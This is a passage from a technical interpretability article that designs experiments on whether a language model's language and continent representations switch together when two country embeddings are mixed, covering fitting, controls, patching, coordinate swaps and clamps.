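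Another approach fits both curves in a trial at the same time. The one-point model lets language and continent have their own steepness and end levels but gives them the same α₀, for a total of seven fitted values. The two-point model gives each its own α₀, for a total of eight. The extra-sum-of-squares F-test compares them:

F = (RSS₁ − RSS₂) / (RSS₂ / (n − 8))

RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the squared errors of the one-point and two-point models, and n is the total number of readings across both curves (102 for a sweep of 50 steps). Rahbar's design includes the same kind of test for steepness, comparing one β shared by two model architectures with a separate β for each.

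For a single trial, the test is too sensitive to be useful. Suppose both transitions are 0.10 wide and the readings differ from the fitted curves by about 0.01. A gap of 0.002 then gives an F of about 6, and anything above 3.9 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The test would favour the two-point model in nearly every trial, even where the gap is a fiftieth of the transition width. Like AICc, the test also assumes that the errors are independent, and in these readings they are not.

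Measuring how much accuracy the one-point model loses is more informative. With a width of 0.10 and a gap of 0.04, a model with a shared transition point halfway between the true ones differs from each curve by up to 0.22 on the scale from 0 to 1. With a gap of 0.002, it differs by up to about 0.01.

The experimenter can also test the models on held-out data. The one-point model predicts that the continent will switch at the same α as the language in that trial. An intermediate model adds a constant delay, estimated from the other 15 pairs. If the transition points are unrelated, neither model should do better than predicting the continent's average for that pair. In the worked example, the one-point prediction has a typical error of 0.089 within pairs, compared with 0.10 for predicting the average. The advantage is small despite a corrected correlation of 0.80 because noise in both transition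 points adds to the prediction error.

### Lessons from the Ignition Index

Several of these problems arise in Rahbar's preprint, although its curves run over layers rather than α. Rahbar calculated an "Ignition Index", the fitted steepness β of the probe accuracy curve, for every combination of model, task and level of input masking. Five of the seven tasks are grammar tests of one type, which is probably why the main text refers to only three tasks. The models include ordinary transformers, the looped model Huginn, and two versions of Mamba, a model without attention.

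As a control, Rahbar shuffled the labels and repeated the procedure on 11 of the models. The average steepness was 113.1 with real labels and 11.8 with shuffled ones. Rahbar concludes that the index measures real linguistic structure, but also reports that three of the four hypotheses fixed before data collection were not confirmed in the predicted direction.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Huginn has the steepest curves and Mamba the least steep | Mamba averaged lowest (68.7), but Huginn (111.0) was below the ordinary transformers (130.0) |
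| Steepness increases with model size within a family | It peaked at middle sizes in GPT-2 and Pythia, and fell with size in Gemma 2 and Mamba |
| Steepness increases as the input becomes clearer | No consistent increase; several models were steepest on heavily masked input |
| Steepness jumps during training when induction heads (attention units that continue repeated patterns) form, at about step 2,000 | One Pythia model jumped at step 256, and a larger one had no significant jump |

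Rahbar later measured steepness across Huginn's loops instead of across its depth, found a value of 234.8, and argues that this supports a refined version of the first prediction. Because Rahbar refined the prediction after the disappointing result, the refined version needs a new test.

A more basic problem is that the units of β are unclear. The preprint defines the transition width as 4.39/β layers, so a β of 113 gives a width of 0.04 layers, but the probes measure accuracy only once per layer. The formula for the starting guess of β also can't give more than 2 per layer, since accuracy can't change by more than its full range between two measurements. If depth instead runs from 0 to 1, as on the preprint's graphs, a β of 113 means a width of 0.9 layers in a 24-layer model and 0.5 in a 12-layer one, which is still too narrow to measure. The reported widths don't show which unit was used,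 because Huginn's is 85 although the preprint lists it with at most 64 layers.

The same steepness would be less of a problem in a country sweep, where it gives a transition width of 0.04, or two steps out of 50. Transitions with a steepness much above 200 would be narrower than one step.

When a transition is too sharp to measure, least squares can increase β without limit. Rahbar capped it at 300, and 116 of the 504 fits (23 per cent) reached the cap. No finite steepness was measurable in these fits, but the preprint includes them in its averages as measured values of 300. Excluding them lowers the average for ordinary transformers from 130.0 to 77.2. For a country sweep, it would be better to report such transitions as "narrower than one step" and to use medians, which depend less on the cap.

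The capped fits also weaken the shuffled-label result. Rahbar notes that most capped fits come from heavily masked input, where accuracy is close to chance and the curve has no clear shape. Shuffled labels should also produce accuracy close to chance, yet with them six of the 11 models had a steepness of exactly 0. A flat curve has no meaningful steepness, and the program can apparently return either the cap or 0 for one. The difference between 113.1 and 11.8 may therefore partly reflect how the program handles flat curves.

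Rahbar reports that transitions are steeper in ordinary transformers than in Mamba, with p < 10⁻¹³, but this treats every fit as independent even though the fits come from only nine transformers and two Mamba models. A rank test on the 11 models' published averages gives p ≈ 0.22. Also, the published average for the two Mamba models together, 68.7, is lower than the average for either one (78.9 and 111.5), which can't happen if all three figures come from the same fits.

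In a country sweep, a probe trained on shuffled labels can't be used to check whether a transition is real. If the whole hidden state jumps from Portugal to Argentina at α = 0.45, its position along almost any direction jumps there too, including the shuffled probe's direction, so that probe's rescaled score would also show a sharp transition. Shuffled probes can still provide a baseline for agreement. If language and continent have a specific connection, they should switch closer to each other than either does to a set of shuffled probes.

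## Why properties can switch together or apart for other reasons

Suppose language and continent pass these tests and switch at the same mixture in every trial. The simplest explanation is that the hidden state ends up representing only one of the two countries, Portugal or Argentina. Everything that distinguishes them would then switch at once, including capital, currency and spelling as well as language and continent. This would happen regardless of how the model represents language or continent.

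Models seem to settle on one word when given a mixture. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, mixed the embeddings of three words with obvious colours, such as blood, grass and sky, using half of the first word and a quarter of each of the others. When asked for the mixture's colour, the model answered 99.5 per cent red, averaged over six triples and ten wordings of the question. Backour also measured the projection share for 1,000 pairs of words, such as whale and atom, or lava and fridge. The resulting score is 1 if the share always equals the mixture and 0 if it jumps at the midpoint. At the last layer, Qwen3.5 scored 0.63 with 0.8 billion parameters and 0.13 with 27 billion, so the larger model was much closer to a jump. But each question asked about a single property, so we can't tell from the answers whether the whole word switched or only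 its colour or size.

### Four countries instead of two

Adding Spain and Brazil makes it possible to change one property at a time.

| | Europe | South America |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | Portugal | Brazil |
| Spanish | Spain | Argentina |

Six sweeps connect these countries. The four along the sides of the square change one property, and the two along the diagonals change both. In a side sweep, the readout for the unchanged property should stay flat. If it moves in the middle of the sweep, either the probes overlap or the mixture is affecting the readout for some other reason.

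Two simple models show what else the square can reveal. In the first, the hidden state settles on a whole country. Each country has a strength s, and the switch from A to B comes where (1 − α)s_A = αs_B, or

α = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

In the second, the model determines each property separately. Spanish replaces Portuguese once the Spanish-speaking country makes up 40 per cent of the mixture, and South America replaces Europe at 60 per cent. The table gives the transition points predicted from invented strengths of 1 for Portugal, 2 for Brazil, 3 for Spain and 1 for Argentina.

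| Sweep | Whole country: all changing properties | Separate: language | Separate: continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal to Spain | 0.25 | 0.40 | no change |
| Brazil to Argentina | 0.67 | 0.40 | no change |
| Portugal to Brazil | 0.33 | no change | 0.60 |
| Spain to Argentina | 0.75 | no change | 0.60 |
| Portugal to Argentina | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Spain to Brazil | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The last row shows why testing one diagonal isn't enough. In the sweep from Spain to Brazil, the language switches from Spanish to Portuguese at 60 per cent Brazil, and the continent happens to switch to South America at the same point, even though the model determines the two properties separately. In the sweep from Portugal to Argentina, they switch at different points.

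The sides also help to distinguish the two explanations. If the model settles properties separately, language should switch at the same mixture in Europe as in South America. If it settles on whole countries, the transition points on the sides should predict those on the diagonals. The ratio α/(1 − α) equals s_A/s_B, so the ratios along a route multiply. The ratio is 0.5 from Portugal to Brazil and 2 from Brazil to Argentina, so it is 1 from Portugal to Argentina, which puts the transition point at 0.50. The route through Spain gives the same result. A real model will probably fit neither pattern exactly, but the experimenter can check which one predicts the diagonals better.

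There is some evidence that a model can treat language and continent differently. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, tested whether they could change one fact about a city inside Llama 2 7B without changing others. They could separate a city's language from its continent but not from its country, and all five of their supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs. If this also holds for country names, language might switch together with the country while continent switches at a different point.

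Cities also allow a control that countries don't. A sweep from Lisbon to Porto changes the word but not the country, language or continent, so neither readout should switch. The dataset that Huang and colleagues built has 3,552 cities. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) reuses these cities after removing ambiguous names, such as Amsterdam, which is also a place in the United States. An experimenter would also need to remove ambiguous names, and to find enough cities whose names are single tokens.

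### When the sweep passes through a third country

The state may switch between whole countries at two points on the way from Portugal to Argentina, for example from Portugal to Spain and then from Spain to Argentina. Intermediate states that fit Spain or Brazil therefore don't show that the model handles language and continent separately.

This could easily happen near the middle of the sweep. If embeddings encoded only language and continent, and the two effects were additive, the four countries would form a parallelogram. The diagonals of a parallelogram cross at their midpoints, so an even mixture of Portugal and Argentina would be the same vector as an even mixture of Spain and Brazil. Nothing in that vector would identify which pair the experimenter had mixed. Real embeddings also contain information specific to each country, which keeps the two midpoints apart. The experimenter can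 measure the distance between them and should expect more readings of Spain or Brazil when it is small.

Other facts about Spain can help distinguish the two explanations. If the state now represents Spain, the J-lens should rank "Spain" or "Madrid" highly, and the state should be close to what the real word "Spain" produces in the same sentence. If only the language has changed, a probe for the capital should still output Lisbon.

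It also helps to choose pairs of countries where no third country has the language of one and the continent of the other. For example, no Asian country is Spanish-speaking, and no South American country is Japanese-speaking. If language and continent still switch at different points between Japan and Argentina, a third country is unlikely to be the reason. If they do so only for pairs like Portugal and Argentina, a third country is the better explanation.

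### Arbitrary labels as control properties

The random labels that Hewitt and Liang used to test probes can also serve as an extra property in the sweep. The experimenter divides the training countries at random into groups X and Y, with Portugal in X and Argentina in Y, and trains a probe to tell the groups apart. The probe's transition point should mark where the state changes from being recognisable as Portugal to being recognisable as Argentina.

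If language, continent and the arbitrary label all switch at α = 0.45, they probably switch together because the model's representation of the country changes there, and there is no sign of a special link between language and continent. If only the arbitrary label switches later, at 0.60, language and continent share something beyond the name.

This comparison requires different training sets for the probes. The arbitrary-label probe has to be trained on Portugal and Argentina, in other carrier sentences, because their groups can't be inferred from other countries. The language and continent probes should be trained without Portugal, Argentina, Spain or Brazil. Otherwise they might partly detect the names themselves, and would then tend to agree with the arbitrary labels whatever the model does.

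A random division of thirty countries will often put more European countries in one group than in the other. The experimenter should therefore balance the groups by language and continent, and repeat the procedure with many divisions. Some divisions will still be easier to learn than others, so the median transition point over all the divisions that a probe can learn is more reliable than the result from any single division.

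### Where the variation between trials comes from

A model's pass through its layers is deterministic, so a thousand repetitions of one trial count as one observation. Models often give varied answers, but only because the software picks each word at random, using probabilities the model has already computed. All useful variation between trials therefore comes from changing the countries or the carrier sentence.

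This means that the experimenter's choice of sentences partly determines how strongly the transition points correlate. Suppose each sentence shifts both transition points by a common amount with standard deviation s, and also shifts each one separately with standard deviation t. The correlation between them is then

s² / (s² + t²)

When s and t are both 0.05, the correlation is 0.50. A more varied set of sentences, with s = 0.15, raises it to 0.90, although the gap between the two properties has a standard deviation of 0.07 in both cases. A high correlation may therefore mean only that some sentences strongly favoured one country, which is a good reason to also report the spread of the gaps.

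### Shifts that affect every property

Several features of the input can shift all the transition points together. Unequal embedding lengths do this because a longer embedding acts like a greater strength s in the whole-country model. A common name may also displace a rare one more easily because it appeared far more often in training. How the names are written may also matter, even when both are single tokens, as it did for the numbers Cacioli tested.

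The carrier sentence can do the same. In "My cousin is taking the train from Madrid to ___", Portugal fits much better than Argentina. Backour's analysis includes a formula that shows how far such a preference could move the switch in the model's answers. Let Δ_A be the log-odds of "Portuguese" over "Spanish" when the input is pure Portugal, and Δ_B the same quantity for pure Argentina. If the log-odds change in a straight line during the sweep, the two answers are equally likely at

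α = ½ (1 + b/L), where b = (Δ_A + Δ_B)/2 and L = (Δ_A − Δ_B)/2

With log-odds of 4 and −4, b is zero and the switch comes at 0.50. If mentioning the train from Madrid adds 1 to both, they become 5 and −3, and the switch moves to 0.625. The sentence probably also favours "Europe", which would delay the switch in continent by a similar amount.

Arbitrary labels provide a way to correct for shifts like this. Let W be the typical transition point for the arbitrary labels in a trial. The partial correlation between language (L) and continent (C) removes what each has in common with W:

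r_LC·W = (r_LC − r_LW r_CW) / √( (1 − r_LW²)(1 − r_CW²) )

If language and continent correlate at 0.80 with each other, and at 0.90 and 0.85 with W, their partial correlation controlling for W is only 0.15, so nearly all their agreement comes from shifts that affect the whole country. Noise in W makes this correction too weak, so W should be an average or median over many arbitrary labels.

A more direct test uses clues about one property. "After years of Spanish lessons, my cousin is moving to ___" favours Spanish-speaking countries but gives little information about the continent. This clue should make both properties switch earlier if the model settles on whole countries, but mainly the language if it settles each property separately. The word "Spanish" may also raise the language score directly, whatever the country. Rescaling each score to its own endpoints removes this effect if the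 effect is constant throughout the sweep.

### What normalisation does to the probes

Some experimenters train their probes on the rescaled copy of the hidden state that each layer's components receive. The usual rescaling divides every number in the state by the root mean square

r = √( (h₁² + h₂² + … + h_n²) / n )

A probe with weights w and offset b then has the score w·h/r + b, which is zero where

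w·h = −b·r

Every probe's score includes the same r, so changing r moves the zero crossing of any probe whose offset isn't zero.

In the following example, w·h rises in a straight line from −6 to 6 for both properties, and r is 1 at both ends of the sweep. The offset is 2 for language and −2 for continent.

| | Language crossing | Continent crossing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| r stays at 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
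| r falls in the middle, as for two orthogonal vectors | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

As the state gets shorter, each crossing moves towards the point where w·h = 0, which is 0.50 for both properties here, so the gap between the crossings shrinks without any change in how the model treats language or continent. The rescaled score removes b, but its halfway point still depends on r unless m is zero, because it lies where w·h = m·r, with m the average of w·h/r at the two ends.

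The example is extreme, because states that point in similar directions lose little length in the middle of the sweep. The experimenter can plot r over the sweep to check whether the effect matters, or train the probes on the state before normalisation. The difference between the J-lens scores for "Spanish" and "Portuguese" has no offset, so its zero crossing doesn't depend on r, provided the normalisation only rescales.

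Carrier sentences can also change r. *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the late layers, the angles between states reflected how similar the model's predictions were, while the states' lengths carried information about the context that did not determine the prediction. A sentence could therefore make the state longer without changing w·h for language or continent. Both crossings would then move, and over many sentences they would appear to vary together.

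Models with random weights also have normalisation, so they may not give a perfectly straight line. Backour made five copies of each of eight models with random weights. The copies' average scores at the last layer ranged from 0.57 to 0.82, where 1 is a straight line. Trained models scored much lower, but some of the bend evidently comes from the architecture. A random copy is therefore a better baseline for a country sweep than a perfectly straight line.

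### Agreement between layers

If language and continent switch at α = 0.45 in twenty consecutive layers, this may seem like twenty confirmations. But the hidden state is a running total, so the state at layer 60 is the state at layer 40 plus everything that the layers in between have added:

h₆₀ = h₄₀ + u₄₀ + u₄₁ + … + u₅₉

If layer 40 already contains a sharp switch in language at 0.45 and later layers add nothing that cancels it, a probe at any of those layers will also find the switch at 0.45. The twenty layers then count as one observation. To see whether later layers contribute to the switch or only pass it on, the experimenter can apply the probe's weights to each layer's update u instead of the running total. Even if an update contains its own switch, it isn't independent evidence, because the layer computed it from the same running total.

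Later layers don't always preserve what they receive. In Qwen3.5-4B, Backour's score fell steadily from 0.68 an eighth of the way through the model to 0.33 at the end. In a Gemma 4 model of similar size, it fell to 0.39 a quarter of the way through, rose to 0.54 halfway through and ended at 0.48. So disagreement between layers can be more informative than agreement.

In late layers, the state at the country's name may also contain information that the model no longer uses. Haim and McNamee gave their models prompts such as "Two months from March is" and shifted the hidden state at the month's name towards that of another month. The answer changed mainly when they did this in the first two-thirds of the layers. In the last third, only changes at the end of the prompt had much effect. If language and continent still agree at "Portugal" in those layers, the agreement may be left over from earlier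 processing.

### Properties that form at different depths

A sweep that reads an early layer might also find that several properties switch together because the model has not yet separated them, so agreement there can be misleading. When Huang and colleagues changed a city's country at layer 8 of 32, the city's other attributes stayed the same only about half the time. At layer 16, they stayed the same 80 per cent of the time.

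Properties can also seem to switch at different points because they form at different depths in the model. If a property is still forming at the layer being measured, the point where its curve switches is hard to locate. In their state-tracking study, Li and colleagues found that some models, but not all, computed the parity of an order before the order itself. Three objects have six possible orders, three of each parity. At about the second layer, a probe for the order gave the correct one a probability of about one-third, as it would if the state contained only the parity.

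Other models in the same study computed the order directly. In some of them, no linear probe could read the parity at any layer, and in others a probe could read it only at the last layer. Yet the order, which determines the parity, was readable. By the same logic, a language probe can fail even if the hidden state identifies the country.

The two solutions would probably behave differently in a sweep. In a model that computes parity early, parity could switch at one mixture and the rest of the order at another. In a model that computes the order as a whole, the two are more likely to switch together. Li and colleagues found that changing only the order of the training data could determine which solution a model learned, and that GPT-2 models were split about evenly between them. If knowledge about countries develops in a similarly unpredictable way, two models with the same design could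 give opposite results in the country test. Testing several training runs would give a better basis for conclusions about language models in general.

### Properties that appear only when a question needs them

Attention can retrieve information about a country from the position of its name when a later question requires it, so the model doesn't have to make every property of the country easy to read at that position. In "My cousin is moving to ___. Which language do people speak there?", the language may become easy to read only at the question, and the continent may never become easy to read.

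A model can also use a property without the property's name appearing in the J-lens. In one trial in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude correctly continued a passage with an adjective, although "adjective" was absent from the readout for that passage. Similarly, "Europe" might be missing only because the prompt contained no question about the continent.

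Fetching can also make the model's answers switch at different points. If attention fetches the language at layer 20 and the continent at layer 30, the two answers depend on the mixed state at different layers. They could then switch at different mixtures even if the two readouts at the country's name switch together.

Finally, a property may be present throughout but weakly encoded. If the raw continent score changes a third as much over the sweep as the language score, the same noise causes three times the error in its transition point. These errors can go in either direction, so they have little effect on the average gap, but they make the gaps in single trials look larger than they are.

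### Signs and controls

Most of these checks use hidden states the experimenter has already recorded. Only the extra pairs of countries, the one-property clues and the reordered questions need new sweeps.

| Cause | Misleading result | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state settles on a whole country | Properties seem specially linked | Arbitrary labels switch at the same point | Both diagonals of the four-country square |
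| The state settles on a third country | Properties seem to switch separately | The third country's name or capital becomes readable | Pairs such as Japan and Argentina |
| Unequal embedding length or word frequency | All properties switch early or late | One country wins early in all its sweeps | Equal lengths and similarly common names |
| Carrier sentence favours one country | Transition points correlate | Correlation falls after adjusting for arbitrary labels | Clues about one property only |
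| Normalisation | Gaps shrink or grow | Transition points differ between raw and normalised states | Probes on raw states |
| Later layers inherit earlier content | Agreement seems to repeat | Later updates contain no switch | One layer chosen in advance |
| Properties form at different depths | Properties seem to switch apart | Gap closes in later layers | Layers where both probes work on new countries |
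| Attention fetches properties later | Answers switch apart | No gap at the country's name | Both questions in one prompt, in either order |
| Weak encoding | Large gaps in single trials | Gap changes sign with a new set of probes | Minimum raw score range, set beforehand |

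## Intervening to test whether properties depend on one representation

Because the experimenter controls α, the sweep shows that changing the mixture makes both language and continent switch. But even if they switch at the same mixture in every trial, how they are connected remains unclear. The model might compute both from one representation of the country, compute one from the other, or use two mechanisms that happen to have the same threshold.

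To test whether properties depend on one representation, an experimenter has to change one property inside the hidden state and see what else changes. In an example from Khorasani and colleagues, the experimenter changes the subject of a sentence from singular to plural and checks whether the model's verb changes from "runs" to "run". In the country test, the experimenter would change the language and check whether the continent changes too.

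### Patching and coordinate swaps

*Activation patching* copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another:

1. Run the model on the sentence with "Argentina" and save the hidden state at the country's name in one layer.
2. Run it on the same sentence with "Portugal", and replace the hidden state at the same layer and position with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the result with ordinary runs on both sentences.

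Patching the whole state replaces everything about the country at once, so language and continent would both change however the model connects them. A coordinate swap is narrower. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the swap starts with the J-lens vectors for two words, here v_P for "Portugal" and v_A for "Argentina". The next step is to find the coordinates c_P and c_A that bring c_P v_P + c_A v_A as close as possible to the hidden state h. Exchanging the two coordinates gives

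h′ = h + (c_A − c_P) v_P + (c_P − c_A) v_A

The part of the state at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

The coordinates need fitting because J-lens vectors are not at right angles. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, and the state contains 4 units of v_P and none of v_A. Its dot product with v_A is 2, so using dot products as coordinates would wrongly imply that the state contains some v_A. Fitting gives coordinates of 4 and 0, which the swap correctly turns into 0 and 4.

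### One swap, several facts

Gurnee and colleagues used these swaps to test whether different facts depend on the same representation. They wrote prompts such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". They then made the same edit for every prompt, exchanging the coordinates for France and China at every token position over a range of middle layers. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

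The larger test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each of 12 swaps per category. At standard strength, the swap produced the new answer in 42 of 48 trials for countries, some of the trials for months, few of those for animals, and none of the 48 for number words. Overall, it succeeded in 76 of 192 trials.

When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, although the new one had often moved up the ranking. Doubling the change raised the total to 101. However, doubling turns coordinates of 4 and 0 into −4 and 8, well beyond the 0 and 4 that an exchange would produce.

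Swaps worked best where the hidden state aligned strongly with the original word's J-lens vector. This alignment was strongest for countries and weakest for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens vectors for number words may not match the directions the model uses. The zero result for numbers therefore doesn't show that each number fact has a separate representation.

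The result is good evidence that, for countries, several properties depend on one representation. If the model had already looked up "French" and "Europe" and relied only on those stored facts, changing the coordinates for the country's name should not have changed its answers.

Swapping one country for the other in a single step can change both the language and continent answers even if the two properties have different thresholds. For example, the language answer might change after 30 per cent of the swap and the continent answer after 70 per cent. A full swap would then give the same result as if both answers changed at the same point.

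The six failures for countries suggest that some facts need a stronger swap than others. Each of the 12 swaps was tried on four questions, and six is not a multiple of four, so at least one swap must have changed the answers to some questions about a country but not others. The wording of the prompts could also explain this. An experimenter could investigate further by increasing the strength of the swap in small steps and recording when each answer changes.

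### Swapping components in Mistral-7B

Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, divided the hidden state differently. The experiment used 25 pairs of unrelated texts and layer 16 of Mistral-7B's 32 layers. One component was the 128 directions in which small changes to the state most affect the model's prediction error, as estimated from 200 texts, and the other was the remaining 3,968 dimensions.

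Bell took one component from text A and the other from text B, then ran the remaining layers. Bell compared the resulting next-word probabilities with those for each text using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. The table gives the median divergences.

| Hidden state | Divergence from A's output | Divergence from B's output | Same top word as A | Same top word as B |
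|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from A | 0.00 | 10.4 | 100% | 8% |
| 128 sensitive directions from B, the rest from A | 0.03 | 10.4 | 96% | 8% |
| 128 sensitive directions from A, the rest from B | 5.91 | 0.59 | 12% | 52% |

Replacing the sensitive directions had almost no effect, while replacing everything else moved the output nearly all the way to B's. Even then, the model's top word matched B's in only about half of the pairs. Bell concludes that the information behind Mistral's predictions is mostly outside the directions to which those predictions are most sensitive.

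The difference in size between the components may explain much of this, since the larger one has 97 per cent of the dimensions. In a separate measurement, Bell found that the 128 directions capture roughly 3 per cent of the squared distance between states, about as much as random directions would. The published results for the swap do not include a comparison with 128 random directions.

The sensitive directions were also unstable. Those estimated from one set of 200 texts accounted for 99 per cent of the measured sensitivity on that set but only 7 per cent on another, so they may not have been especially sensitive for the 25 test pairs.

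A small component of a representation can still have a large effect on a model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues used questions that depend on an unstated intermediate concept, such as "spider" when asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. They built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the J-lens, then split it into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it redirected the answer in 61 per cent of 90 trials. Swapping the rest redirected the answer in 28 per cent.

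The Mistral experiment shows that an output can depend on one component of a state and not on another. It can't show whether language and continent depend on the same representation, because neither component represents a particular property. It also can't locate a threshold, because the published results cover only no swap and a full swap, although Bell's formula allows partial swaps.

### Holding one property fixed during a sweep

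An experimenter could test the connection between language and continent by combining a sweep with a *clamp*, which holds part of the hidden state at a chosen value. They would first sweep from Portugal to Argentina without the clamp, then repeat the sweep with the language part held at its value for pure Portugal and check whether the continent's transition point moves. Finally, they would hold the continent part and check whether the language's transition point moves.

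Let the columns of a matrix L be the directions that represent language, and let L⁺ be its pseudoinverse, which reads off a state's coordinates along them. At each layer, the clamp is

h′(α) = h(α) + L L⁺ (h(0) − h(α))

This gives the state the same language coordinates as pure Portugal and leaves everything at right angles to the language directions unchanged.

Gurnee and colleagues used a similar clamp without a sweep. Swapping the part of the intermediate concept outside the J-space redirected 28 per cent of answers. The share fell to 6 per cent when they also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their values from the unmodified run. Most of the effect therefore depended on later layers writing the new concept into the J-space.

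For the country sweep, the expected results depend on how the two properties are connected. The last column adds a third clamp, on the coordinates for the country names.

| Connection | Continent switch, language held at Portuguese | Language switch, continent held at Europe | Both switches, country name held at Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared switch, with both properties contributing to it | Later | Later | Later or never |
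| One shared switch, with both properties only reading its result | Unchanged | Unchanged | Never |
| Chain in which language drives continent | Much later or never | Unchanged | Depends on what drives language |
| Independent switches, each working directly from the mixture | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The third clamp is necessary because clamping only language or only continent can't distinguish independent switches from a shared switch that determines both properties. Even the third clamp doesn't prove that the properties share a threshold. Both could depend on a country representation that changes gradually, each with its own threshold, and clamping that representation would stop both from switching. The experimenter therefore also has to check that the country coordinates themselves jump during the ordinary sweep.

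#### How large a shift to expect

If both properties contribute to a shared switch, the shift could be small. Suppose the state switches to Argentina when the total evidence for it reaches one half, and language supplies a fraction w of that evidence. With language held, the transition point is

α = (0.5 − w v) / (1 − w)

where v is 0 if the experimenter holds language at Portuguese and 1 if they hold it at Spanish.

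| Language's share of the evidence (w) | Held at Portuguese | Not held | Held at Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

At w = 0.04, each clamp moves the switch by only one step of a 50-step sweep, so the experimenter would need finer steps near the transition. Using both clamps also helps to distinguish a real dependence from general disruption. With a real dependence, the two clamps should move the continent's transition point in opposite directions, and there is no obvious reason for general disruption to do this.

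#### Evidence for a chain

A model is unlikely to infer the continent from the language alone, since people speak Portuguese and Spanish on both continents. It might rely more on language when it isn't given a country name. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and asked which currency was used before the euro where that language is spoken. When they swapped the coordinates for "Spanish" and "French" while Claude read the question, it answered "Franc" instead of "Peseta".

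Layer depth can help establish the order in a chain. In the experiments with an unspoken intermediate step, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swaps of the answer. If the language representation determines the continent representation, changing the language part should likewise stop affecting the continent after a certain layer, while changing the continent part directly should still work.

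#### When to start the clamp

Clamping the language representation has to start before the switch forms. Once a layer has written "South America" into the residual stream, holding language fixed in later layers may not affect the continent, even if language helped produce it. In the country sweep by Gurnee and colleagues, much of the narrowing happened before J-lens readouts became meaningful, so the experimenter would need language directions from probes trained on those earlier layers.

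The experimenter should also rescale the continent score using the endpoints of the ordinary sweep. If the clamp prevents the continent from switching fully, rescaling to the clamped sweep's own endpoints would hide this.

### Overlap, unusual states and repair

If the language and continent directions overlap, holding one fixed partly fixes the other. Suppose 30 per cent of the change in the continent score comes from its overlap with the language directions. With language held at Portuguese, the rescaled continent score can reach only 0.7. If the transition is 0.10 wide, the score crosses 0.5 about 0.02 later than it would without the clamp. This equals the shift predicted above for w = 0.04, although no part of the model has responded to the clamp.

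To avoid this, the experimenter can use a continent probe at right angles to every language direction, so that the clamp can't change its score directly. The experimenter can also run a sweep from Portugal to Brazil as a check. Language should stay Portuguese throughout, so clamping it should hardly move the continent's transition point. If the point does move, the language directions probably contain information about the continent.

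The clamp can also miss some of the language information. When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "Spanish" and "French", Claude named French as the passage's language but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Holding the J-lens coordinates for "Portuguese" and "Spanish" fixed could therefore leave enough language information elsewhere to influence the continent. A separate language probe, not used in the clamp, can show whether language stayed fixed.

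Khorasani and colleagues judge an intervention by its completeness (whether the target property changed as intended) and its selectivity (whether other properties stayed the same). They combine the two in a harmonic mean, so a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 give only 0.45. In the country test, the experimenter can't use the continent to measure selectivity, because the test is meant to find out whether the continent depends on language. The experimenter needs other properties that are unlikely to be connected to language.

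Near the end of a clamped sweep, the hidden state combines almost everything about Argentina with Portuguese, a combination that ordinary text would rarely produce. Khorasani and colleagues note that feeding a model blended embeddings throughout text generation quickly ruins its fluency. A clamp at one position is milder, but it could still shift the point where the continent switches by disturbing the model generally. Clamps of the same size along random directions, or along the directions for two unrelated languages, would measure this effect.

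Later layers may also undo an intervention. When Bell deleted the 128 sensitive directions from Mistral's state at layer 16, the output changed by a median divergence of only 0.065, compared with 5.85 for the same kind of deletion in GPT-2 Small. Bell interprets this to mean that Mistral's remaining layers can recover from the unusual state. But the directions were unstable, so the deletion may have removed little of importance.

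Clamping the language at one layer may leave the continent unchanged even if the continent depends on language, because later layers may restore the language. Clamping it at every later layer too prevents this but makes the hidden states more unusual. The experimenter should run both versions, each with its own random-direction control. If the continent's transition moves only when the later layers are clamped too, and the random clamps don't move it, later layers were probably restoring the language.

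## What shared or separate transition points would show

The sweeps, controls and clamps could show any of four patterns. Language and continent may switch together, in a fixed order or independently, or one may switch while the other changes gradually. Each pattern has simple explanations, such as a single feature of the country's name, and more ambitious ones, such as a workspace that many processes read.

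### All properties switch together

The simplest possibility is that every probe detects which country's name is present. Arbitrary labels would then switch at the same point too.

Another possibility is that the model looks up all its facts about a country at once. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes such a lookup in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it combines the two words into a key, which the MLPs use to retrieve what the model knows about him. "Basketball" and "Chicago" become available at the word "Jordan", before the model can tell whether the text will need either. If "Portugal" works the same way, language and continent would switch together because one key retrieves both.

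To distinguish a lookup from name detection, the experimenter can remove the directions for the two country names from the hidden state and rerun the probes. A probe that only detected the name should then fail, while a probe that read a separately stored fact should still work.

Nanda also considers that the model might have a general "Frenchness" direction, representing Paris as Frenchness plus "is a capital city" and France as Frenchness plus "is a country". A similar direction for Portugal would make its language and capital switch together, but perhaps not its continent, since many other countries are in Europe. He thinks this is unlikely in Claude. A shared direction should make swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer work about equally well, but in the layers between the intermediate step and the answer, swapping the intermediate concept worked much better. The two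 swaps did work about equally well on some prompts in Qwen3.6-27B.

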